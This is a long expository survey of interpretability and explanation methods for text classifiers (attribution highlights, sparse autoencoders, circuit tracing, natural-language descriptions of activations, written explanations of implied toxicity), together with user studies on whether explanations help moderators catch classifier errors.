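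The methods disagree, so the next step is to replace the words they rank highest. Replacing "gripping" with the neutral "recent" lowers the probability from 0.93 to 0.44, while replacing "watch" with "programme" lowers it only to 0.92. Replacing both gives 0.43, so "gripping" was not masking a large effect of "watch". The highlight on "gripping" therefore describes the classifier better. Integrated gradients, which ranked "watch" highest, has probably failed, though its baseline may make it measure something different. Agreement between the other two methods would not have been enough without this test, since they could share a bias.

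**Comparison with human rationales.** People asked to justify the label "negative" would probably mark "watch nine times". Integrated gradients comes closest to their choice but describes this classifier worst, so starting with this comparison would have led to the wrong method. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) measures agreement with people separately from faithfulness. The comparison is useful at this stage because it shows what the classifier should have used, and so what kind of training examples it needs.

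One can test the reader by showing them the highlight on "gripping" and asking what score the sincere version will get. A reader who expects a much higher score has assumed, without support from the highlight, that the classifier noticed the irony but gave it too little weight.

In this example, the classifier caused the wrong label, and integrated gradients probably caused the misleading highlight. Other results would suggest different causes, and some would leave the cause unclear.

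| Result | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Changing the implied fact has no effect, but changing the top word does | classifier |
| Changing the top word has no effect, alone or together with other words | attribution method |
| The highlight correctly predicts the effect of edits, but the reader expected something else | reader |
| Context corrects the label of the ironic version only | unclear: the text lacked the information, or the classifier could not infer it unaided |
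| Changing the implied fact has an effect, but the words involved have low scores | unclear: the method is wrong, or the words interact in a way that single scores cannot show |
| Methods disagree, and the top words of each pass a removal test | unclear: either cue is enough, or the methods measure different things |
| Careful readers disagree about whether the review is ironic | unclear: the reference label may be wrong |

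Even if the classifier had labelled both the ironic and the sincere version correctly, it might have relied on a phrase such as "nine times" without inferring boredom. If the result also holds for examples that mention yawns, ceiling tiles and exits, a single memorized phrase is an unlikely explanation, but many memorized phrases would produce the same scores.

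## Can the implied step be found inside the model?

We cannot tell from tests on altered texts whether a classifier inferred boredom from a remark about a watch or memorized many phrases that tend to appear in complaints. But the two kinds of classifier should differ internally. One that infers boredom might reach a similar internal state after reading that someone glanced at a watch, yawned or counted the ceiling tiles, even though these remarks share no word that signals boredom.

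Every layer of the network computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The list for "watch" starts as the word's embedding, and later layers add information from the rest of the sentence. The activations can therefore represent an idea that no word in the text expresses.

### Splitting activations into features

A single number in the list is hard to interpret, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the activations $x$ as a much longer list $h$ in which most entries are zero. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which uses the technique to detect AI-written text, gives the usual formulas:

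$$h = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,h + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is usually a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and $b$ to minimize

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert h\rVert_1$$

The first term penalizes errors in rebuilding the activations from $h$, and the second penalizes large or numerous non-zero entries. Researchers call each entry of $h$ a feature and name it after the texts that activate it. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, but the formula doesn't require features to be meaningful to people.

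### From Dallas to Austin

The clearest example of a traced inference comes from a language model, not a classifier. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". It could have inferred that Dallas is in Texas, which the text never says, and then recalled the capital of Texas. It could also have memorized the answer from a similar sentence. A highlight on "capital" and "Dallas" would fit both explanations.

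The researchers looked for the missing step as follows:

1. They trained a more readable substitute for the model's neurons. It resembles a sparse autoencoder and has 30 million features across all layers.
2. For this one text, they calculated how strongly each active feature influenced later features and the answer. The result is a graph that leads from the input words to "Austin".
3. They grouped features with related meanings. In the simplified graph, the Dallas group activates a Texas group, and the word "capital" activates a group that makes the model name a capital. The last two groups together promote "Austin".
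4. They changed the activity of these groups in the original model and recorded its answers.

The last step matters most, because the graph describes the substitute and could be wrong about the model. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas group, the Texas group became less active and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the group for naming a capital, the model no longer answered with a capital.

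They then ran the same question with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features for California. In the Dallas question, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorized link between Dallas and Austin would not produce that answer, and a general push towards Californian words could just as well have produced "Los Angeles".

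The graph also contained a direct connection from the Dallas features to "Austin", so the model seems to have used a shortcut alongside the inference. An explanation that mentioned only Texas would be incomplete.

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from these successes. Understanding one graph usually took an hour or two. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the features Lindsey and colleagues manipulated belong to the substitute, even though the answers came from the original model. Šekrst and Geld still treat the experiment as the best available standard, because a wrong explanation would probably have predicted an answer that the model did not give.

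A similar experiment on a classifier would be less conclusive. The Dallas question has many possible answers, and the swap produced the one the researchers' explanation predicted. A sentiment classifier may have only two labels, so almost any disturbance could produce the other one.

### What happens to "not"

Internal analysis can also show how words in the text combine. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote 648 pairs of unfinished sentences that differ only in a negation, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and the same words without "not". They compared the scores that six language models gave to two possible answers, one correct for each version.

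The models preferred the correct answer in 92% to 97% of the sentences without a negation, but in only 45% to 58% of those with one. Adding the negation shifted the scores in the right direction in at least 95% of the pairs, but often by too little to change the answer.

This affects how readers may interpret highlights. If we explain the correct answer's lead over the wrong one in a negated sentence, the leave-one-out score of "not" is positive whenever adding "not" increases that lead. For Llama-3.1, this happened in 97.4% of the pairs, although the model got 49.5% of the negated sentences wrong. So in at least 46.9% of the pairs, "not" would get a positive score for supporting an answer the model did not prefer. The score is correct, but a reader could easily conclude that the model had understood the negation.

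Zhou and colleagues traced many of the errors to attention in later layers, which promoted words associated with the negated concept, such as "frog" after "not an amphibian". When they restricted this attention to the first token and the current one, accuracy on negated sentences rose to between 64% and 69%. These figures are somewhat inflated because they chose the best layer for each model using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy.

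They then asked how two of the models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, process negation when they do it correctly. A model might suppress the negated concept, for example by making "gas" less likely after "not a gas". It could also construct a representation of "not a gas" that promotes words such as "solid".

The evidence favours construction, though both happen. Attention first moves information about "not" to the position of the word it negates. By layer 4, a linear test on the activations at that position detected negation in the sentence almost perfectly. Attention in the middle layers then carries the combined meaning to the end of the sentence, where the model produces its answer. Disabling this attention around layer 14 of Llama's 32 sharply reduced accuracy on negated sentences.

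To find out what the middle layers were passing on, the researchers converted those layers' attention outputs directly into scores for words in the vocabulary. The outputs promoted "solid" for "not a gas" and "inland" for places not near the ocean. In over 80% of the sentences, another language model judged that at least one of the ten most promoted words fitted the negated phrase. In just over 30%, it found a word related to the original concept among the ten most suppressed.

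One suitable word at any of nine layers was enough to count as constructing the negated meaning, so 80% is a generous estimate of how often a model does this. But the researchers applied the same standard to suppression, so the gap between the two figures is more informative than either figure alone.

If a sentiment classifier handles "not bad" in the same way, it combines the two words into something like "acceptable" at the position of "bad". A highlight based on attention in a later layer might then mark "bad" and leave out "not", because that layer uses the combined meaning stored at "bad". Leave-one-out would still mark "not", because it removes the word from the input. Neither highlight would show that the classifier had combined the two words into a new meaning.

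The study doesn't establish that classifiers work this way, because its models completed factual sentences rather than classifying text. Its negations were also explicit words such as "not" and "cannot", and models may handle "seldom" and "unhappy" differently. Many of its phrases divide things into clear categories, whereas "not bad" is weaker than "good".

### When a feature's label is wrong

The explanation of the Dallas answer depends on the Texas features representing Texas. Because there can be thousands or millions of features, researchers usually have a language model label them. The model reads passages in which a feature is active and describes what they have in common. Researchers then check how well the description predicts the feature's activity in other passages. The label is itself an explanation, so it can be plausible without being faithful.

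In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested labelled features of Llama 3.1. The table shows four features whose labels mention coffee.

| Label (shortened) | What activates the feature |
|---|---|
| mentions of coffee and related terms | coffee words, whatever surrounds them |
| references to coffee | "coffee", but also "coffin" |
| references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee | "cup of poison", but not "coffee" alone |
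| topics related to coffee | "Africa" in "coffee from Africa", but not in "zebras from Africa" |

The feature that responds to "coffin" seems to detect the letters "coff". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model used words such as "casket" instead. The feature's activity and its effect on the output are consistent with each other, but neither fits the label. The drinks feature may be a sensible representation of whatever someone is drinking, in which case only its description is wrong.

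The labels were also a poor guide to the differences between features. Three features in different layers had the same label, "references to coffee", but responded to different words. Ronge and colleagues also took five coffee features from a single layer and listed ten terms that should fit each label. Only two of the five lists activated the matching feature more than the other four features.

These are selected examples, so they show that labels can fail but not how often. Some labels worked well, including one for expressions of regret and sadness. Even an accurate label can mislead about a particular text. For example, Lindsey and colleagues found that one of the Texas features in the Dallas example responds to Texan law and government, which have little to do with that question.

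A feature labelled "boredom" would need the same scrutiny. It might respond to the letters "bor", or to any mention of a watch during a performance. One could test whether it activates on descriptions of people yawning or counting ceiling tiles, but not on a description of someone checking a watch because they have a train to catch.

### Turning activations into sentences

Newer methods describe activations in ordinary English and need no list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The first turns an activation $h$ into a description $z$. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation as $R(z)$. Training reduces the error

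$$\lVert h-R(z)\rVert_2^2$$

The descriptions can mention things that a text only implies, such as a user's occupation. In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the message, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". A highlight on "vodka" would therefore have looked convincing but been misleading. The researchers later found faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language.

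The descriptions also contain many false statements. A description of a text about a historical dynasty might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading for themes and trusting a claim more if it recurs over several tokens. In their classification task, accuracy based on the descriptions of Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86% during training. But they note that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all their tests, so the result does not show that the descriptions reveal anything a reader of the text would miss.

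Šekrst and Geld object to the training goal itself because a description can contain enough information to rebuild an activation without being correct about what the activation does. After the remark about the watch, "a theatregoer checks the time" might be enough, whether or not the model had represented boredom. Because the copy that writes the descriptions is a language model, it might also infer boredom from traces of "watch" and "interval" that the original model never connected. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that this is less likely when the copy receives only one activation and not the whole text.

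If a description doesn't mention boredom, that proves little either. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that models trained to answer questions about another model's activations could fail to name a concept that was still recoverable from their own internal states. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims in the descriptions and drew on several layers and positions at once. They also found that long training can make the descriptions less useful for some auditing tasks.

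### Applying this to classifiers

Researchers have begun to use sparse autoencoders on text classifiers. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) uses them to extract concepts that influence a language model's labels. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) present a tool for inspecting the features these autoencoders extract and apply it to a BERT classifier that sorts news articles into four topics. Their autoencoder turns the 768 activations at each token into 6,144 features, of which only eight can be active at once.

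The tool ranks features by the classifier's results on the articles that activate them. For example, a developer can look for features where a large share of the activating articles are about technology but were misclassified as business news. One feature responded to sports statistics and was usually activated by articles that the classifier correctly labelled "Sports". The ranking shows which features accompany an error, but not whether they cause it.

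Five doctoral students who tried the tool found that it sometimes showed too little text to reveal what a feature represented. It displayed only a few words around the token that activated the feature most. Copying those words into the tool's test box could also give different activations, because the feature depended on other parts of the article.

News topics usually depend on words in the article. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test on implied toxicity or sarcasm, using either features or activations turned into sentences.

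Such a test could use pairs of ironic and sincere reviews like those about the watch, with many different signs of boredom. Researchers would look for a feature that is active only in the ironic versions, then suppress it and see whether the classifier then treats them as praise. Openly negative reviews should keep their label, and suppressing unrelated features by the same amount should have little effect. The intervention is necessary because a model can represent the right information in its middle layers and still give the wrong answer, as the experiments on negation show.

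## Can a written explanation supply what a highlight leaves out?

A highlight on the review "I looked at my watch nine times before the interval" can mark "watch" or "nine times", while a written explanation can state what the review implies, that the writer was bored. The explanation could still be wrong about the review, or it could be right about the review but wrong about the classifier, whose prediction may not have depended on the writer's boredom. A reader can catch the first mistake, but not the second, by checking the explanation against the review.

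### Stating what a text implies

In 2020, Sap and colleagues introduced Social Bias Frames, a format for recording what an offensive post implies. Along with categories such as whether the post is offensive, it records the group the post targets and the statement it implies about that group. For example, the invented post "They've sent a woman to fix the lift, so I'm taking the stairs" targets women and implies that they are bad at technical work. A highlight could mark "woman" and "stairs", but no words in the post state the insult.

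*HateMirage* (Kasu, Biradar and colleagues, 2026) divides each explanation into three fields: the target, the commenter's intent and the implication. Its 4,530 comments spread hatred through debunked claims, such as the claim that a country released the coronavirus on purpose. GPT-4 wrote the reference explanations with the help of fact-checking articles. To check its work, people wrote their own explanations for 500 comments, and the researchers measured how similar the two sets were in meaning. They also compared explanations from seven small open models with GPT-4's. In the table, 1 means identical.

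| Field | GPT-4 compared with people | Comments with similarity above 0.9 | Best small model compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.75 | 208 of 500 | 0.66 |
| Intent | 0.70 | 7 of 500 | 0.62 |
| Implication | 0.58 | 0 of 500 | 0.56 |

The implication field has the lowest scores, but it holds the comment's possible effect on society, such as fueling public anger, rather than an implied statement of the kind that Social Bias Frames records. Two careful people could predict different effects, and the study does not report how similar two human answers would be. Most targets are one or two words long, which makes a near-perfect match easier. The last column also measures resemblance to GPT-4, so a model could gain points by writing in GPT-4's style, as Kasu and colleagues acknowledge.

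One comment began "Hey Brother" and accused an organization of spreading the virus, and a model mistakenly identified "Brother" as the target. For other comments, models gave stock answers about spreading hateful narratives, which would fit almost any comment in the dataset. Adding fact-checking articles to the prompt changed the implication scores by less than two points out of 100 for every model.

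### Looking up the missing background

Some implications depend on knowledge that a model lacks or fails to use. *RAGing Against Misogyny* (Crescenzi, Muti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether giving a model relevant reference material would help. The test used 1,120 Italian Facebook comments and 2,344 English posts, chosen because their misogyny is implied, although some of the English posts contain slurs. For each text, a program searched Wikipedia, a slang dictionary and two books on misogyny, then added results from one of these sources to the prompt of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The model labelled the text and wrote out what the text implied.

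Elena Cecchettin spoke publicly about violence against women after her sister's murder. When someone suggested she should be woman of the year, an Italian commenter replied by calling for "the dignified silence of relatives". Without background, the model's explanation was that women are exploited to attract audiences. When it was given a Wikipedia article about the murder, its explanation was that women who speak publicly about their suffering are not dignified, which is much closer to the insult.

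Two of the researchers rated explanations of 100 texts in each language without knowing which system had written each explanation. An explanation got 2 points for identifying the implied assumption with clear support, 1 for capturing part of it and 0 for an unsupported or invented claim.

| Source of background | Italian | English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 1.35 |
| Wikipedia | 0.66 | 1.08 |
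| Slang dictionary | 0.77 | 1.30 |
| Books on misogyny | 0.93 | 1.36 |

Crescenzi and colleagues call this score faithfulness, but it measures whether an explanation fits the text and the retrieved passages, not whether it describes how the model chose its label.

Background helped with the Italian comments, though even the best average was below 1. It made little difference to the English posts, except that Wikipedia, which rarely had anything relevant, scored lower. When raters picked their favourite explanations, they preferred those based on retrieval by 88 to 18 in Italian and 86 to 27 in English. These figures exaggerate the benefit because raters saw about two such explanations for every one without background, so random choices would also have favoured retrieval. A fairer comparison is how often raters chose each type when it was available. In Italian, they chose 41% of the explanations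 based on the books and 22% of those without background, compared with 54% and 46% in English.

Better explanations did not always come with more accurate labels. The model labeled 97% of the English posts as misogynistic without background, but only 72% with passages from the books. In Italian, the passages raised the figure from 89% to 92%. Every text in the study was misogynistic, so a model that gave every text that label would have scored 100%. The small Italian gain may only mean that the passages made the model more likely to label any text misogynistic.

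Earlier studies by Muti and colleagues found that language models often reach implied assumptions through word association instead of reasoning. Crescenzi and colleagues found the same pattern even with retrieval. One English post mocked a woman for thinking that women could be "forever alone", which the writer considered impossible. The slang dictionary correctly identified "roastie" as an insult for women, but the model's explanation was about promiscuity, which the insult suggests, and missed the joke about loneliness. For an Italian comment that played down women's fear of violence by presenting men as the real victims, the search returned a slang verb for exposing one's breasts because its entry shared words with the post under discussion.

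*CAuSE*, whose explanations missed the antisemitism in some memes, could not look anything up. One explanation was that the meme promoted negative stereotypes about Muslims, and another was just "This meme is offensive." The language model that writes these explanations is the smallest version of GPT-2, from 2019, and it receives the classifier's internal representation of the meme instead of the meme itself.

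Most of the models in these studies are small or old. The best models of late 2026 would probably identify more implications correctly, but that would not show whether the classifier used those implications.

### Explaining oneself and explaining another model

A large language model can label a review and then explain its answer. The same network produces both the label and the explanation, but nothing in ordinary text generation ensures that the explanation describes how the network produced the label, even if it reads like a first-hand report. If the model writes its reasoning before the label, the reasoning can influence the label, but so can factors the reasoning omits.

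A classifier like BERT returns only a label, so a second model has to write the explanation. If that model sees only the text and the label, it can give a reason why someone might choose the label, but it has no information about why the classifier did. *CAuSE* gives its writer access to the classifier as follows:

1. The classifier turns the picture and text into a list of numbers, from which its final layers compute the label. The writer receives a converted version of this list in place of its first token.
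2. The writer learns to produce explanations like those in the training data. People wrote these for two of the datasets. GPT-4o wrote those for the memes, and the researchers checked them.
3. A copy of the classifier's final layers reads the writer's output and has to predict the classifier's label. This trains the writer to keep the classifier's decision recoverable from its output.
4. The researchers take activations from one input and put them into the classifier while it processes another, then do the same in the copy. Training rewards the copy for changing its output in the same way as the classifier.

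To test CAuSE, the researchers altered the classifier's internal list until its label changed, then checked whether the label from CAuSE changed to match. They combined the rate of agreement with the share of usable outputs into a score out of 100. For VisualBERT, a classifier that answered questions about photographs, CAuSE scored 40.2, while a model trained only to imitate human explanations scored 11.4. But the imitation model's explanations shared more words with the human ones, with an overlap of 0.57 against 0.33 for CAuSE. The researchers describe this as a trade-off between faithfulness and plausibility.

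The test is weaker than the word "faithfulness" suggests because it compares labels, not reasons. If the classifier's label is "offensive", the explanation "offensive because it promotes harmful stereotypes" passes, and so would any other reason after "because". In one example, a classifier answered "yes" when asked whether a photograph showed a storm, and CAuSE wrote "yes because it is black and white". The paper suggests that the classifier may have relied on the lack of colour instead of the dark clouds. That would be useful to know, but finding out would require testing the classifier on a colour version of the photograph.

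### When the explanation is a list of words

A model's explanation of its own label is easiest to check when it consists of words from the input, because researchers can test it by removing those words. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) asked four open language models to label texts and then pick out the words that justified each correct label. Agreement with human rationales was mostly moderate for English film reviews, with kappas between 0.4 and 0.6. Kappas ranged from 0.12 to 0.48 for signs of forced labour in news articles, where the evidence can be implicit, and from 0.12 to 0.24 for claims about the climate.

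The researchers then masked words in the reviews and news articles and measured how far the correct answer's lead over the alternative fell. Masking the words the models had picked reduced this lead at least as much as masking the words people had picked. It also reduced the lead faster at first than masking the words ranked highest by layer-wise relevance propagation or gradient times input.

Only the comparison with human rationales is fair. Brandl and Eberle tested the models' words and the human ones on the model to find which were most damaging to mask, and masked those first. For the attribution methods, they used each method's own ranking. When they masked the models' words in random order, the steep early fall disappeared. The attribution methods also gave high scores to structural tokens, such as the marker at the start of the prompt, which no one would offer as a reason.

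Carvalho, Gonçalo Oliveira and Silva (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Explanations for Hate Speech Classification in Portuguese*, which drew on 7,000 Instagram comments. They used SHAP and LIME to explain two classifiers based on decision trees, and asked two language models to list the words behind their own labels. The table shows how many points the F1 score fell after the researchers removed the chosen words.

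| Classifier | SHAP | LIME | Human rationale | Random words | Classifier's own list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 39 | 28 | 25 | 19 | – |
| XGBoost | 37 | 28 | 27 | 18 | – |
| Llama 3, 8B | – | – | – | – | 21 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | – | – | – | – | 22 |

Carvalho and colleagues conclude that SHAP and LIME are more faithful than the language models' explanations. But no classifier in the table has both kinds of explanation. The tree-based classifiers treat a comment as a collection of separate words, so removing the important ones makes them perform much worse, whereas a language model may recover the meaning from the words that remain. The researchers also didn't remove random words from the language models' inputs, so we don't know whether a fall of 21 points is large for Llama.

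The amount of text removed differed too. For the random forest, SHAP selected an average of almost 12 words per comment, when the average comment has only 12 to 15. Llama listed about 2.5 words and Gemma about 4. The researchers also tried several cut-offs for SHAP and LIME and reported the one that produced the largest fall. A better test would apply SHAP to Llama, remove as many words as Llama had listed, and compare the resulting fall with the fall from removing Llama's own words.

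### When the explanation is free text

Removal tests can also check part of a free-text explanation, namely the words it quotes. Hu and Lee (2026), in *HateXScore*, do this for explanations of hate speech labels. Let $p(T)$ be the model's probability that text $T$ is hateful and $Q$ the words that the explanation quotes from it. If the model labels the text hateful, the quotation score is

$$|p(T)-p(T \text{ with } Q \text{ masked})|$$

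If the model labels the text harmless, the score is 1 minus this difference. The full HateXScore averages the quotation score with three other checks: whether the explanation states a conclusion, whether it names a protected group, and whether these parts are consistent with the label.

The scores of five models on HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech detectors, show that accurate labels can come with poor explanations.

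| Model | Accuracy | Quotation score |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-8B | 92.7% | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 92.2% | 0.81 |
| Mistral-7B | 85.3% | 0.16 |
| Gemma-27B | 85.1% | 0.33 |
| Gemma-9B | 83.8% | 0.55 |

The last three models have similar accuracy, but their quotation scores differ widely. When Mistral labelled a post correctly, the words it quoted often seem to have had little effect on the label. The paper's example of a "correct label" with a "weak explanation" is a post about cutting immigration, but the model's label for that post disagreed with the dataset, so the average scores are better evidence.

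The quotation score is poorly suited to implied meaning. An explanation scores 0 if it quotes either none of the text or all of it. But when a post is hateful only by implication, there may be no particular word to quote, or every word may contribute. An explanation that correctly states the implication could therefore score 0.

Hu and Lee also looked at cases where the model disagreed with the dataset's label. Human annotators sided with the model 75% of the time if its explanation had a HateXScore above 0.5, and 23% of the time otherwise. Hu and Lee take this as a sign that the score can reveal doubtful labels. But the annotators read the explanations, so a well-argued one may also have persuaded them.

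Another way to test an explanation is to change the input. In a test that Atanasova and colleagues proposed in 2023, the researcher inserts a word and checks whether the new explanation mentions it. As *CAuSE* points out, the insertion may leave the label unchanged, in which case the explanation need not mention the word. The test also depends on exact words. If "checked my watch" becomes "held my breath" and the label changes to "positive", "the writer was gripped" is a sensible explanation, but it contains none of the new words.

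Models' step-by-step reasoning can omit factors that biased their answers and justify wrong answers instead, as Turpin and colleagues found in a 2023 study cited by Patil (2025) in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*. Patil also cites a 2024 study by Madsen and colleagues, which found that the faithfulness of explanations varied with the model, the task and the type of explanation. A good result for one model is therefore weak evidence about another.

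Patil's experiment compared explanations by the language model DeepSeek-R1 with the words that influenced simple linear classifiers. In film reviews that DeepSeek labelled correctly, its explanations mentioned 28% of the strongest words for the linear classifier's label and 13% of the strongest words against it. When DeepSeek was wrong, the figures were 21% and 20%. Patil suggests that the explanations follow evidence in the text rather than being freely invented.

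The pattern could have a simpler explanation. The linear classifier's label determined which words counted as "for" and "against", so if DeepSeek assigned a different label and its explanation supported that label, the explanation would tend to mention words that counted as "against". This would happen even if DeepSeek made up its argument after assigning the label. Patil acknowledges that the comparison does not measure faithfulness to DeepSeek's own decision process. In a check on news articles, DeepSeek's accuracy was 84.8% after the words that most supported the linear classifier's label were removed and 85.4% after random words were removed, so DeepSeek seems to have depended little on those supporting words.

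### Easier to read, harder to check

A written explanation can mention something the input only implies, such as boredom or antisemitism, which a highlight cannot do. But researchers can test a highlight directly, if imperfectly, by removing the highlighted words. They cannot test the written explanation this way, because the input has no word for the implied meaning.

A written explanation can be tested if it makes predictions. If a classifier labels the watch review "negative" because it shows boredom, the label should change for a sincere version of the review and stay the same for a version that shows boredom in other ways. "The review has a negative tone" makes no such predictions, so it is harder to prove wrong and less useful to the reader. According to Patil, earlier research found that language models' explanations often don't help people predict how the model will treat similar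 inputs.

### Combining the two

Sun argues for combining forms of explanation and proposes using highlights to guide written ones. The system writing the explanation would receive the words that influenced the classifier's output, or pairs of words that interacted, and build its explanation around them. This should at least stop it from citing words that did not affect that output.

Studies of combining highlights with written explanations have found mixed benefits. In the LiTEx study, GPT-4o's explanations came no closer to human ones when it first predicted which words people would highlight. The study used these predictions rather than attribution scores, so it provides little evidence about whether attribution scores would help. Brandl and Eberle mention a more favourable 2025 result from Wang and Atanasova, who compared several ways for a model to improve its written explanation through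 its own feedback. Extracting words from the input worked best.

*CAuSE* uses highlights to judge existing explanations. A multimodal language model received LIME's scores for each input and ranked the explanation from CAuSE against those from two simpler versions of the system. The maximum score was 2, and a method that always tied with the others would average 1. CAuSE averaged 1.08 on memes, 1.15 on pairs of pictures and sentences, and 1.01 on questions about photographs. These advantages are small and depend on both LIME's scores and the model's rankings being right.

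Even if a highlight marks exactly the words a classifier used, the language model writing the explanation still has to supply the implied step. Suppose a classifier labels the watch review "negative" only because "watch" was common in the complaints it was trained on. A faithful highlight would mark "watch". Given the review, the label and this highlight, a capable language model would probably write that the reviewer kept checking the time out of boredom. That explanation fits everything the language model was given, but the classifier never connected the watch with boredom.

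## Which explanations help people catch a classifier's errors?

A faithful explanation helps a moderator only if it makes a wrong label easier to notice. An explanation can also fail because of its reader, so researchers have to test explanations on people. They usually ask people to judge posts with and without explanations and count the correct answers.

### Highlights beside an unreliable prediction

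In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) used 96 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. They deliberately included many that a toxicity model had misjudged, so that there would be errors to catch. First, 108 people gave their own opinions of the comments, with 54 opinions per comment.

Then 480 other people guessed what share of the first group had called each comment toxic. They chose one of four ranges (up to 25%, 25–50%, 50–75% and over 75%) and earned five cents for each correct guess. The researchers divided them into six groups of 80, and each person judged 48 comments. Some groups saw the model's guess, and some saw red highlights on the words it treated as toxic. Two groups saw shorter highlights, which marked either the most telling passage or the words that a simple classifier classifies as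 toxic in any context.

| Shown with the comment | Correct | Too low | Too high | Same as model | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 43.2% | 10.2 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 43.6% | 9.8 |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 53.5% | 11.9 |
| Prediction, highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 53.3% | 10.0 |
| Prediction, one passage | 52.6% | 35.7% | 11.6% | 51.9% | 10.7 |
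| Prediction, toxic words | 51.8% | 34.6% | 13.5% | 53.1% | 9.9 |

The model was right only 37.5% of the time, so its predictions could help only people who knew when to ignore them. The people who saw the predictions did not know when to do so. They agreed with the model more often, which made them more accurate where it was right and less accurate where it was wrong. Adding highlights to the prediction saved time but had no significant effect on accuracy or agreement. The experiment was designed to detect a change in accuracy of about five points, so it could have missed a smaller benefit.

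When people saw highlights without a prediction, their false negatives rose from 27.6% to 35.3% and their false positives fell from 17.9% to 13.3%. These rates and the share of correct answers add up to 100%, so a false negative here is evidently a guess that was too low, not necessarily a toxic comment that someone considered harmless. When people also saw the prediction, highlights changed both error rates in the same directions, but not significantly.

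Carton and colleagues suggest that people focused on the highlighted words and overlooked toxicity elsewhere. The model usually highlighted nothing in comments it predicted to have low toxicity, and highlighting made people more likely to accept these predictions. This is a problem for implied toxicity, because readers could easily take a lack of highlights to mean the comment is harmless.

### How readers distort a highlight

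People can also misread the scores themselves. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 people 150 short sentences from online reviews, with the words shaded in red. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how important one word in each sentence had been to a sentiment model. The researchers had chosen the shades at random, so only a word's shade should have affected its rating.

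The shade had by far the largest effect on ratings, but other factors also mattered. Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters, probably because a longer word covers a larger patch of colour. They were lower in longer sentences and rose gradually during the experiment. Participants also rated strongly positive or negative words higher than their shades justified. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3, explaining that it was unclear why a full stop would be important.

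Word length also mattered in a German study about fact-checking and in a second English study, which used integrated gradients instead of random shades. The second English study did not find the effect of positive and negative words, and the German study did not test for it. If the effect is real, readers might underrate the words a classifier relied on when criticism is implied, as in "I checked my watch twice before the titles had finished", where every word is emotionally neutral.

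When Schuff and colleagues replaced the shading with bars, which take up the same space for every word, the effect of word length disappeared, but most of the other distortions remained.

A word's neighbours can also affect its rating. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment with 100 people and sentences from Wikipedia. When the shades were random, a darker word on the left could raise the next word's rating if the two formed a phrase, such as "New York", while a darker neighbour that was not part of the same phrase tended to lower it. With SHAP scores, the effect within phrases came from the word on the right instead, so the details may depend on how the scores are distributed.

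Readers therefore seem to combine the scores of neighbouring words according to how the words belong together in English, which may not be how the classifier combined them. Neither of these studies asked people to find errors, so we don't know how often such misreadings would change a moderator's decision.

### BiasX: writing out what a post implies

*BIASX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations that state what a post implies. The explanations used the Social Bias Frames format, which gives a targeted group and an implied statement. For harmless posts, the explanation instead gave a reason to allow the post, for example that it contained swearing but no prejudice.

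All 454 participants judged the same 30 posts. Ten were subtly toxic, ten were harmless but looked toxic, and ten were easy. The researchers chose the 20 hard posts from a toxicity classifier's mistakes, picking ones whose correct label they agreed on. Participants chose one of four responses, from allowing a post to blocking it, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct responses.

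| Explanation | Subtly toxic | Harmless but looks toxic | Easy | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1 | 56.0 | 85.4 | 61.8 |
| Targeted group only | 45.9 | 57.7 | 81.5 | 61.7 |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 46.5 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 61.8 |
| Written by experts | 51.3 | 63.7 | 84.4 | 66.5 |

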